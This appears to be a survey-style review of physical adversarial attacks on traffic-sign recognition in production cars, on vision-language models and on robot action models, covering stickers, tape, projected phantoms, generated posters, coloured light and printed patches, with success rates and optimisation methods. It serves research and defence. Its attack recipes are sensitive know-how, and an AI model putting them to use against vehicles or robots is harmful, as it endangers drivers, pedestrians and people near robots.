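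Every update requires a new round of projecting and photographing. To test every combination of three projectors, three light levels, three distances and three angles, the team ran the whole process 81 times. In a smaller test on six coloured cups, they computed three patches per cup with 50 passes each, half the usual number, for a total of 900 passes. Each finished patch suits one scene, and the object must stay still. Outdoors, the confidence rose and fell between updates instead of declining steadily. It ended at 0 for a parked car and 0.39 for a stop sign, but because it fluctuated so much, these final values depend partly on when the team stopped.

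PAPLA also seemed to work better from further away. The median drop in confidence for the model car was 0.65% at half a metre and 76.5% at 1.5 metres. But beyond 1.5 metres the detector failed to detect the car even without a patch, so the best results came at the limit of the detector's range.

### What a result has to state

Two success rates are comparable only if both papers give the conditions behind them:

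- The number of frames, and the number of separate objects, prints and approaches they came from.
- The distances, preferably with the object's width in pixels. In Yuan and Zhang's photographs from nearly straight ahead, success was 63% within a metre and 25% beyond three, so an average depends on how many pictures came from each distance.
- The angles, measured during the test. Braunegg and colleagues had to ask three people to judge them from the photographs afterwards, and all three agreed on only about 70% of the pictures.
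- The light level in lux, since a projection that works at dusk may fail in daylight.
- For a detector, the confidence at which a detection counts.
- Whether a person cropped the images by hand, as Eykholt and colleagues did.
- The error rate without the attack, in the same places and light.

Even when papers count the same frames, their attack success rates can differ because they account for the clean error rate in different ways. In Hingun and colleagues' test on photographs, Faster R-CNN missed 20.2% of signs without a patch and 50.5% with the smallest patch. Counting every miss gives a success rate of 50.5%. Subtracting the clean misses, as Yuan and Zhang do in some of their tests, gives 30.3 percentage points. Counting misses only among the signs that the detector found without the patch, as Hingun and colleagues do, gives 39.2%.

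## Attacks on traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars, 2019 to 2025

Most published success rates measure the share of individual frames or photographs in which an attack works. A car approaching a sign photographs it dozens of times and combines the results before it shows a speed limit or brakes. Fooling the detector in half the frames may therefore have no effect on the car, or may be more than enough to change what it displays or does. Manufacturers keep their software secret, so researchers who test production cars usually can't compute gradients and see only what appears on the dashboard.

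### Early demonstrations on production cars

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on the wipers and lane-keeping of a Tesla Model S, though not on its reading of signs. The car turned on its wipers when a neural network gave a camera image a high score for rain. The researchers had broken into the car's computer, so they could feed images to the network and read the scores. A particle swarm search raised the score of one image from 0.01 to 0.82 with changes that people could hardly see, but the team could not reproduce those changes outside the computer. They then put a television in front of the car and searched for patterns to display on it, using the score the car computed from its own camera. A texture somewhat like water started the wipers.

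The team could make the car stop detecting a lane line only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. Creating a false line was easier. A few small stickers at a junction led the car into the oncoming lane while it was steering itself. Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's reply that drivers can override the system at any time and should be ready to do so.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) was the first to report a physical attack on a commercial sign classifier, using altered speed limit signs under real driving conditions. In 2020 researchers at the security company McAfee reported an attack on two 2016 Teslas with Mobileye EyeQ3 cameras. They put stickers designed to fool their own classifier on a 35 mph sign, and the cars read the limit as 85. The researchers then reduced the stickers to a much simpler alteration, a single two-inch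 strip of black tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3, and the cars still made the same error. With cruise control on, one car began to accelerate towards 85 mph before the driver braked. A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera read the sign correctly, in what McAfee called very limited testing.

Mobileye replied that this was not an adversarial attack because the altered sign could also confuse a person, according to CDRinfo's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Car Into Speeding*. McAfee's researchers wrote that many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it, but that does not show whether they read the number correctly. The production camera was easier to fool than the researchers' own classifier, which withstood stickers in random places.

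Researchers at Ben-Gurion University used ordinary pictures instead of computed patterns. Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above* describes a test in which a drone projected a speed limit sign onto a building as a Renault Captur drove past. The car's Mobileye 630 Pro, which only informs the driver, reported a limit of 90 km/h instead of 30. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues called such pictures "phantoms" in *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020). An image of a pedestrian projected onto the road made a Tesla Model X slow from 18 to 14 mph. In a test described in their *Demo* (2021), the team put a stop sign into half a second of an advertisement on a 42-inch television, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road.

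The Tesla acted on the camera image even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors could not have detected a solid object there. Nassi and colleagues suspect that it follows a "better safe than sorry" policy. They built a defence from four small networks that assess an object's light, context, surface and depth. In their tests, it detected 99.4% of phantoms without false alarms.

A phantom is a simple case of an appearing attack, which makes a system report a sign that isn't there. It differs from most attacks in this literature because a person also sees a stop sign, but knows from the surroundings that it is only a picture.

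### From missed detections to missed stops

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks that hide a stop sign from a detector would make a self-driving car run the sign. In such a car, a tracker takes over from the detector after several detections in a row and drops the object only after several misses in a row, so occasional misses make no difference.

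The team printed stop signs altered by three published methods: RP2 (the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues) and the later SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They filmed the signs from a car's usual position in the lane, at distances from 45 metres to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector missed them in each of nine distance ranges. They then made the detector in a simulated car miss the sign at the same rates.

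The table shows miss rates averaged over the nine ranges. The figures for the ordinary sign come from averaging the paper's detection rates in the same way.

| Attack | Detector | Altered sign missed | Ordinary sign missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLOv2 | 71% | 66% |
| SIB | YOLOv3 | 53% | 44% |
| FTE | YOLOv3 | 53% | 44% |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 41% | 26% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5% | 0% |

None of the attacks made the car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph in settings where it reliably stopped for an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues contrast this with an average success rate of about 45% on the detectors. But the detectors also missed the ordinary sign 36% of the time on average, mostly because several of them could not detect any stop sign at long range. The attacks added only about 9 percentage points, so part of the gap between the detectors and the car comes from counting misses that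 would have happened without an attack.

The added misses also came at distances that mattered little for braking. At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. YOLOv3 still detected the SIB sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the tracker was already following the sign when the car had to brake.

The team then changed how the attacks were computed. Earlier versions of expectation over transformation (EOT) had sampled all sign sizes equally often. A sign's width in the image, $s$, is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car at constant speed records far more frames of a small sign than of a large one:

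$$p(s) \propto \frac{1}{s^2}$$

For example, if a sign is 20 pixels wide at 40 metres, the car drives 20 metres while the sign grows to 40 pixels, but only 5 metres while the sign grows from 80 to 160. The new method samples sizes in these proportions. It also excludes distances too short for the car to stop and those at which the detector could not detect an ordinary sign.

With both changes, the simulated car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average. The rate ranged from 10% to 100% across six combinations of attack, detector and speed, each tested in ten runs. With only one of the changes, the car ran the sign in 20% to 28% of runs. These were white-box attacks.

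The original result of zero also depended on how hard the car was assumed to brake. When the team assumed gentler braking at 35 mph, which meant the car had to react from further away, the unmodified FTE attack caused violations in 20% and 50% of runs with two different trackers. That comparison did not include an ordinary sign. The gap between the earlier and redesigned attacks was even smaller for pedestrians. An earlier patterned T-shirt, designed to hide its wearer, led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned one led to collisions in 82%.

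The simulation probably somewhat understated the strength of hiding attacks because it randomized the detector's misses frame by frame. A real detector tends to miss a sign in several consecutive frames, and consecutive misses make a tracker drop an object.

### Four cars on a rooftop

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the same three hiding attacks on real cars. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, labelled C1 to C4. The four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but they do not reveal which of the five they left out or which label refers to which car.

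Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs, giving five functions to attack. One car, C2, recognised both. The original code for the three attacks was not public, so the team rebuilt them. On research detectors, the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better. The team computed each attack separately against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, hoping it would transfer to the cars. With three attacks, two detectors and five functions, there were 30 combinations.

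The researchers drove each car past each sign three times on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons with 25,000 to 30,000 lux of ambient light. An attack on a stop sign succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign before the car passed it. An attack on a speed limit sign succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the limit as the car passed, because these cars display a new limit only then.

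In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed all three times. In the other two, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5, the attack hid the stop sign from C2 every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers. The original rates ranged from 18.9% for RP2 to 89.8% for FTE. FTE's developers had also reported success on one unnamed car, but the attack failed on all four cars here.

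The 51.6% and the 6.67% are not directly comparable, because the original papers tested research detectors and mostly counted frames, while this test counted whole passes. With only three passes, an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail every time in about 6% of tests, so some of the 28 failures could come from moderately successful attacks, but not all of them could. The cars moved at 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof, which gave them about six times as long to recognise each sign as they would have at 30 mph and so made signs harder to hide.

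Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by the five brands, including one they did not test, so it is closer to an upper limit than a lower one.

### A sign the car remembers

The team found that some cars keep a sign in memory until they have driven past it, and named this design spatial memorization. To test this, they showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. In every trial, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there. An ordinary tracker drops a hidden object within about three seconds.

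One detection is enough for a car with this kind of memory. A hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, but an appearing attack has to succeed only once. Suppose the car has 30 chances to detect a sign, and the outcomes are independent. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance succeeds overall in

$$0.9^{30} \approx 4\%$$

of passes. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each chance succeeds in

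$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{30} \approx 96\%$$

of them.

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures that researchers can calculate without a car. Let $d$ be the distance from which the detector can see an ordinary sign, $v$ the car's speed and $t$ the shortest view that the car will remember. The car then has $d/(vt)$ chances. If the attack's success rates in $n$ equal distance ranges are $f_1, \dots, f_n$, the measures for hiding and appearing attacks are

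$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

A hiding attack that fails completely in one range scores zero, however well it does in the others.

These measures reversed the ranking of two attacks from the SIB paper. In white-box tests, its hiding attack succeeded in 87% of frames, about three times the rate of its appearing attack. By the new measures, the hiding attack scored 45% and the appearing attack 88%. When the team tested transfer to six other detectors, the hiding attack scored 12% and the appearing attack 64%. RP2's white-box hiding rate fell from 57% to 7%.

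The independence assumption is unrealistic. Neighbouring frames show the sign from almost the same angle and in the same light, and the same network processes every frame, so an attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If the attack either succeeded on all 30 chances or failed on all of them, the hiding attack in the example would succeed in 90% of passes and the appearing attack in 10%. If the chances fell into five independent groups of six, with the same outcome within each group, the figures would be 59% and 41%. The rooftop results also suggest strong dependence, since each combination had the same outcome all three times.

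The scores also depend heavily on $t$, which is unknown. The cars remembered a sign after one second, the shortest time the team tried, so the true value could be much lower. Over 30 metres at 30 mph, a car has about two chances to recognise the sign if $t$ is one second and 45 if it is a twentieth of a second. An attack with a 90% success rate at every distance would score 79% in the first case and 1% in the second. The team averaged over this whole range.

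Memory cannot explain all the failures on the rooftop, as the results for each function show:

| Car | Sign | Remembers the sign | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |

C1 did not keep detected signs in memory, which should have made it the easiest target, but every attack on it failed. The only attacks that succeeded were on a car that did keep them in memory. Most of the attacks may have failed because they did not transfer to the cars' networks.

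### Pictures that a car reads as signs

If memory makes appearing attacks more effective, production cars should be more vulnerable to them. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack on two cars from leading brands. Their method, DiffSign, produces a poster meant to look like street art or an advertisement, but which a detector identifies as a traffic sign of the attacker's choice.

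DiffSign uses Stable Diffusion, a program that turns random noise into a picture matching a written description. The attacker describes a stop sign but replaces the lettering with something else, such as a painted ghost. The program then adjusts the starting noise, along with another of the generator's inputs, to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_s + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_d$$

The detection loss $\mathcal{L}_d$ is large while the detector's score for "stop sign" is below the level that counts as a detection. The similarity loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ uses CLIP, which compares pictures with text, to keep the picture close to the description of the ghost. Without this loss, the attack worked just as well on the detector, but the word "STOP" often reappeared in the picture. For signs that were rare or absent in Stable Diffusion's training data, such as Chinese speed limits, the program starts from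 a picture of the real sign, which raised the success rate in digital tests from 15% to 83%.

The team printed posters 60 cm square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. YOLOv5, the detector used to compute them, reported the chosen sign in 83.3% of frames overall:

| Poster | Sunny, 18,000 lux | Cloudy, 7,000 lux | Night, 80 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read as a stop sign | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
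| Read as a 5 km/h limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

The posters used on the production cars were designed to be read as a 5 km/h limit and, on one car, as a "children crossing" sign. The team drove past each poster ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the poster straight ahead or to the side. Because of the memory effect, they moved the car away after each pass to clear its memory. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of passes. The team judged success by the display alone and did not report whether either car braked. The paper reports emergency stops only in a driving simulator, where they occurred in all ten runs.

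This result is far better than any hiding attack achieved on the rooftop, probably because of memory, which makes a single detection during the approach enough, and because the attack transfers better between detectors. In digital tests, DiffSign's stop-sign pictures fooled eight detectors 83% of the time on average, while the SIB appearing attack succeeded 99% of the time on its own detector but under 7% on six of the other seven.

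Ma and colleagues write that they do not fully understand why their pictures transfer so well. The pictures keep much of a sign's shape and colour, and the team's tests suggest that detectors rely on these features while people rely on the text. With the text removed, detectors still recognised 82% of the pictures as stop signs, but people recognised only 19%. Resemblance alone is not enough, though, since an earlier method that used the same description but no detection loss succeeded only 15% of the time.

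The posters were only moderately inconspicuous. Of 121 people surveyed, 21% thought the picture contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for an actual one. When asked whether the poster was likely to appear in daily life, 41% said yes, compared with 12% to 14% for the earlier computed patterns.

### Shadows and sunlight on production cars

Nobody appears to have published a test of shadows or reflected sunlight against a production car's sign recognition. The closest tests used the false lane markings made of sunlight, which fooled an add-on lane-keeping device in a real car, and the projected phantoms, which were made with artificial light.

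The shadow attack of Zhong and colleagues changes the speed limit a classifier reads instead of hiding the sign. It is unclear how a car's memory of earlier readings affects such attacks. Wang and colleagues point out that this depends on which reading the car keeps when it reads two different limits on the same sign. If it keeps the first, the shadow has to work from far away, when the sign covers few pixels, but if it keeps the latest, the shadow only has to work over the last few metres. In Zhong and colleagues' outdoor video, the classifier misread every frame, so either rule would have given a wrong limit, but they had computed the shadow against that same classifier. On a production car, the attacker would have to rely on a shadow computed on a different classifier, and shadows computed on the two small sign classifiers worked much less well on larger networks.

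## Attacks on vision-language models and robots, 2021 to 2026

A car's sign recognition system chooses from a short list of signs. A vision-language model links pictures to text, so it can describe a scene or answer questions about it. Newer models that control robots turn a camera picture and a written instruction into movement.

### Handwritten labels

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) fooled CLIP with a handwritten note. CLIP matches pictures to written descriptions, and it labelled an apple "Granny Smith" with 85.6% confidence. When the team stuck a note reading "iPod" on the apple, the label changed to "iPod" with 99.7% confidence.

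CLIP learned from pictures and captions on the internet, where writing in a picture often names the thing it shows. Goh and colleagues found units in the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, so a word in the scene can count as evidence that the thing is there. An attacker can therefore mislead CLIP with a handwritten word. This attack needs no optimization, unlike the toaster sticker of Brown and colleagues, and large handwriting stays easy to read in a camera image.

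### A triangle of coloured light

*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (April 2026) describes an attack called MSLA, which shines a coloured triangle onto the scene. The corners lie on a circle, as in *RFLA*, but three free angles allow a triangle of any shape. Together with the circle's centre and radius and three colour values, that makes nine numbers. The radius is at most a fifth of the picture's shorter side, so the triangle covers no more than about 5% of a square picture. A genetic algorithm looks for the triangle that minimises

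$$\log p(\text{correct label}) - H(p)$$

where $H(p)$, the entropy, is high when the model spreads its probability over many labels. The entropy term lowered the accuracy of four CLIP models by only two to five percentage points more than the logarithm alone.

The MSLA team also showed the altered pictures to larger models that write captions and answer questions. GPT-4 graded the output, and the table shows its scores as percentages:

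| Model | Captions, clean | Captions, coloured light | Answers, clean | Answers, shadow | Answers, coloured light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.6 | 56.2 | 68 | 67 | 24 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.1 | 56.3 | 64 | 64 | 26 |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.2 | 41.7 | 45 | 44 | 3 |
| BLIP-2, CLIP encoder | 75.1 | 53.9 | 63 | 50 | 6 |
| BLIP-2, EVA-CLIP encoder | 75.0 | 49.9 | 54 | 54 | 10 |
| InstructBLIP | 76.5 | 59.4 | 68 | 62 | 15 |

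The team computed the triangles against image encoders from the CLIP family, which these models also use, so the attack transfers more easily than it would to an unfamiliar model. All six models are small, with at most 7 billion parameters. The paper suggests that larger models resist the attack better, but the two LLaVA models are the same size and their caption scores fell by different amounts, 22 and 16 points.

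The digital triangles can also darken bright areas, which a flashlight cannot do. For the physical test, the team put a paper cut-out and a coloured plastic sheet in front of a flashlight. They filmed everyday objects under the light for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod. Models mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control. The paper gives the share of misread frames for individual examples but no overall success rate. In those examples, the light fooled OpenAI's CLIP in fewer frames than it fooled EVA-CLIP or OpenCLIP, although OpenAI's model had been the easiest to fool digitally.

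### Whether vision-language models resist light and shadow

LAMDA, a method by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, is based on the premise that vision-language models are strongly robust to unseen attacks, which the LAMDA experiments did not test. The evidence for it comes from the same group's *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, in which they trained such models on German signs and tested them on shadowed ones. The shadows counted as unseen because the models had not trained on attacked images. The training was essential, because without it six models labelled only 1% to 31% of signs correctly. Shadows were the only attack on signs in that test, so it provides no evidence about added light.

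The MSLA team attacked models with no extra training, using photographs of everyday objects, and searched for the light that worked best against each encoder. The two tests therefore measured different things, and their results are compatible. In the team's own comparison with earlier attacks, shadows barely changed LLaVA's answers, and Hsiao and colleagues' light spots lowered the accuracy of the four CLIP models by at most three points. These models were still vulnerable to a coloured triangle optimised against their encoders.

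### From a picture to a movement

A vision-language-action model receives a camera image $x_t$ and an instruction $l$, such as "put the bottle into the pot", and outputs an action:

$$a_t = f(x_t, l)$$

In OpenVLA, a widely used open-source example, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers. A second component converts these into the form a language model uses to represent words. The language model processes them together with the instruction and outputs seven numbers: three to move the robot's hand, three to turn it and one to open or close the gripper. The robot carries out the action, takes another picture and repeats the process.

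OpenVLA chooses each number in a robot action from a fixed list, much as a language model chooses a word. An attacker with the model's weights can therefore compute a patch almost as they would for a classifier, but to cause a wrong action instead of a wrong label.

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) introduced the first patch attacks on these models. One of them, UADA, pushes the robot's action as far as possible from the correct one. According to *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), UADA relies on entries that are farther apart in OpenVLA's list producing movements that differ more. Another attack, TMA, steers the robot towards an action that the attacker chooses.

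### Patches in simulation

Most of the later results come from LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of ten tabletop tasks. Attack success usually means the share of attempts in which the robot fails its task, including failures that would have happened without the attack.

The first attacks computed the patch using frames from a whole task. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, June 2026) limited the attacker to the first few frames. The attack places the patch where the model's attention to the instruction is strongest, then optimises the pattern to draw attention away from the named objects and bend the hand's path sharply.

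When the new attack used 30 frames, at most about a seventh of the time allowed for a task, OpenVLA failed 81% of attempts on average. The older attacks caused failure rates of 55% to 59% with the same frames. With only ten frames, the new attack's average failure rate fell to 59%. The attacker still needs information from inside the model.

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, disguised the patch as an ordinary picture. Their method, DURA, uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. It starts with a normal picture, adds noise to a compressed version $z$ of it, and alternates between removing noise and steering the result towards the attack:

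$$z \leftarrow D(z) - s\,g$$

$D$ is one noise-removal step, $g$ is the direction in which the robot's action moves away from the attacker's target, and $s$ is the step size. Without access to the weights, the program estimates $g$ by comparing the actions produced by many random variations of the picture.

Without a patch, OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of attempts. An ordinary picture in the scene raised the failure rate to 39.5%, so a fair test needs that control. DURA's disguised patches raised it to 100% when the attacker had the model's weights and to 86.0% when the attacker did not, though the latter attack used about 200,000 queries per patch. The undisguised UADA also reached 100%, so the disguise did not weaken the attack. Han and colleagues assessed the appearance of DURA's patches with formulas rather than human observers. The results they label "physical" came from tests in the simulator,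 using patches computed on a model trained on real robot data.

### One patch for several robots

In *One Patch, Many Policies* (November 2026), Liu, Lin and colleagues tested whether a patch transfers between policies, the models that choose a robot's actions. They computed a 25 cm square patch on one policy, FastWAM, to change its internal representation just before it produces an action, so they didn't have to choose a particular wrong movement for each task. They then laid the patch under an object that the robot had to handle.

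Each entry in the table is the percentage of tasks completed in 400 simulated attempts. For comparison, the team adapted the method from *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), an earlier attempt to make a patch that works on any policy.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Earlier method | New patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5 | 62.3 | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.3 | 81.0 | 36.8 |
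| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86.0 | 74.5 | 38.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3 | 87.5 | 66.3 | 50.0 |
| π0 | 93.0 | 76.3 | 49.0 | 26.0 |

The new patch lowered success by 37 to 56 points more than a random patch did on the four policies not used to compute it. On FastWAM, which was used to compute it, the random patch lowered success about half as much as the new patch did.

The patch's position mattered as much as its pattern. With the same patch at three other places on the table, success rates were 51% to 91%. In six tasks with two objects, the team moved the patch under the second object. The robots then completed only 7 of 300 attempts, but in 90% of the failures they had handled the first object correctly. An attacker could therefore move the patch to choose which object the robot fails to handle.

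### Errors that grow or fade

A classifier's mistake on one frame does not change the next photograph. A robot's mistake does, because the robot has moved. Let $e_t$ be the hand's distance from its proper path and $d$ the error that the patch adds at each step. A simple model is

$$e_{t+1} = \lambda e_t + d$$

If the robot corrects a fifth of its position error at each step, $\lambda$ is 0.8. When the patch adds an error $d$ of 1 cm per step, the total error levels off at 5 cm and fades once the patch is gone. If the error instead makes the next action worse, $\lambda$ may be 1.1. The total error then reaches 57 cm after 20 steps and keeps growing even after the patch is removed. This can happen because these models learn by imitating demonstrations, which may contain few examples of recovery from an unusual position.

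A real robot has no single value of $\lambda$, but both patterns appear in experiments. Wang and colleagues found that one group of short, tightly constrained tasks was harder to disrupt because the robot could correct small deviations before the task ended. On long tasks, deviations accumulated until the robot ran out of time.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured what remains after a patch disappears. They pasted a patch into the simulated camera images, removed it at a chosen moment and let the robot continue. Two controls added errors of the same size to the robot's actions, either in random directions or always in one direction. The table shows how often the robot still completed a long task:

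| Time since the patch took effect | Computed patch | Errors in one direction | Errors in random directions | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 seconds | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| 0.8 seconds | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 2 seconds | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |

The same robot completed all of these tasks when there had been no attack. The controls show that neither the size of the errors nor their steady direction explains most of the lasting damage, and Wu and colleagues did not identify the cause. No object left the workspace, and every failure came from running out of time.

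A defence therefore has to act quickly. In a separate test with the patch still in view, the team switched to a version of the model retrained on attacked images. The system completed 47.4% of long tasks when the switch came after 0.4 seconds and 20.5% when it came after 2 seconds, compared with 7.7% without the switch. Each figure averages three training runs with only 26 episodes each. Retraining on states reached during attacks worked no better than pasting patches onto ordinary training images.

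### Tests on real robots

In the 2024 paper on the first patch attacks, UADA had a reported success rate above 43% on a real robot. Two later teams reported success rates with and without the attack. Wang and colleagues printed an 18 cm square patch and fixed it facing the camera above a robot arm. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues put a patterned ball 6 cm across in front of a two-armed robot. They computed the pattern without the models' weights, by running simulated tasks with two slightly different patterns at a time and adjusting towards the more disruptive one.

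| Attack | Model and task | Completed without attack | Completed with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | OpenVLA, bottle into pot | 72% | 12% |
| Printed patch | OpenVLA, toy between bowls | 58% | 8% |
| Patterned ball | RDT, average of five tasks | 43.2% | 17.6% |
| Patterned ball | Pi0, average of five tasks | 60.2% | 28.4% |

The patch results come from 50 attempts per task in each condition. Yang and colleagues do not state how many attempts they made on the real robot. Neither team reports a control with a plain or randomly patterned object of the same size, so some of the drop in success may come from having an unfamiliar object in view. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, a random patch lowered success by 7 to 33 points. The printed patch lowered it by 50 and 60 points, so its pattern probably contributed. The ball lowered success by 26 and 32 points, which is within the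 range for a random patch.

Han and colleagues showed their disguised patch to a real robot arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm froze when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it and froze again when they put it back. They demonstrated this on one task and gave no success rate. The demonstration shows that a robot can recover from an attack that makes it stop as soon as the patch is gone, because it has not moved into an unfamiliar position.
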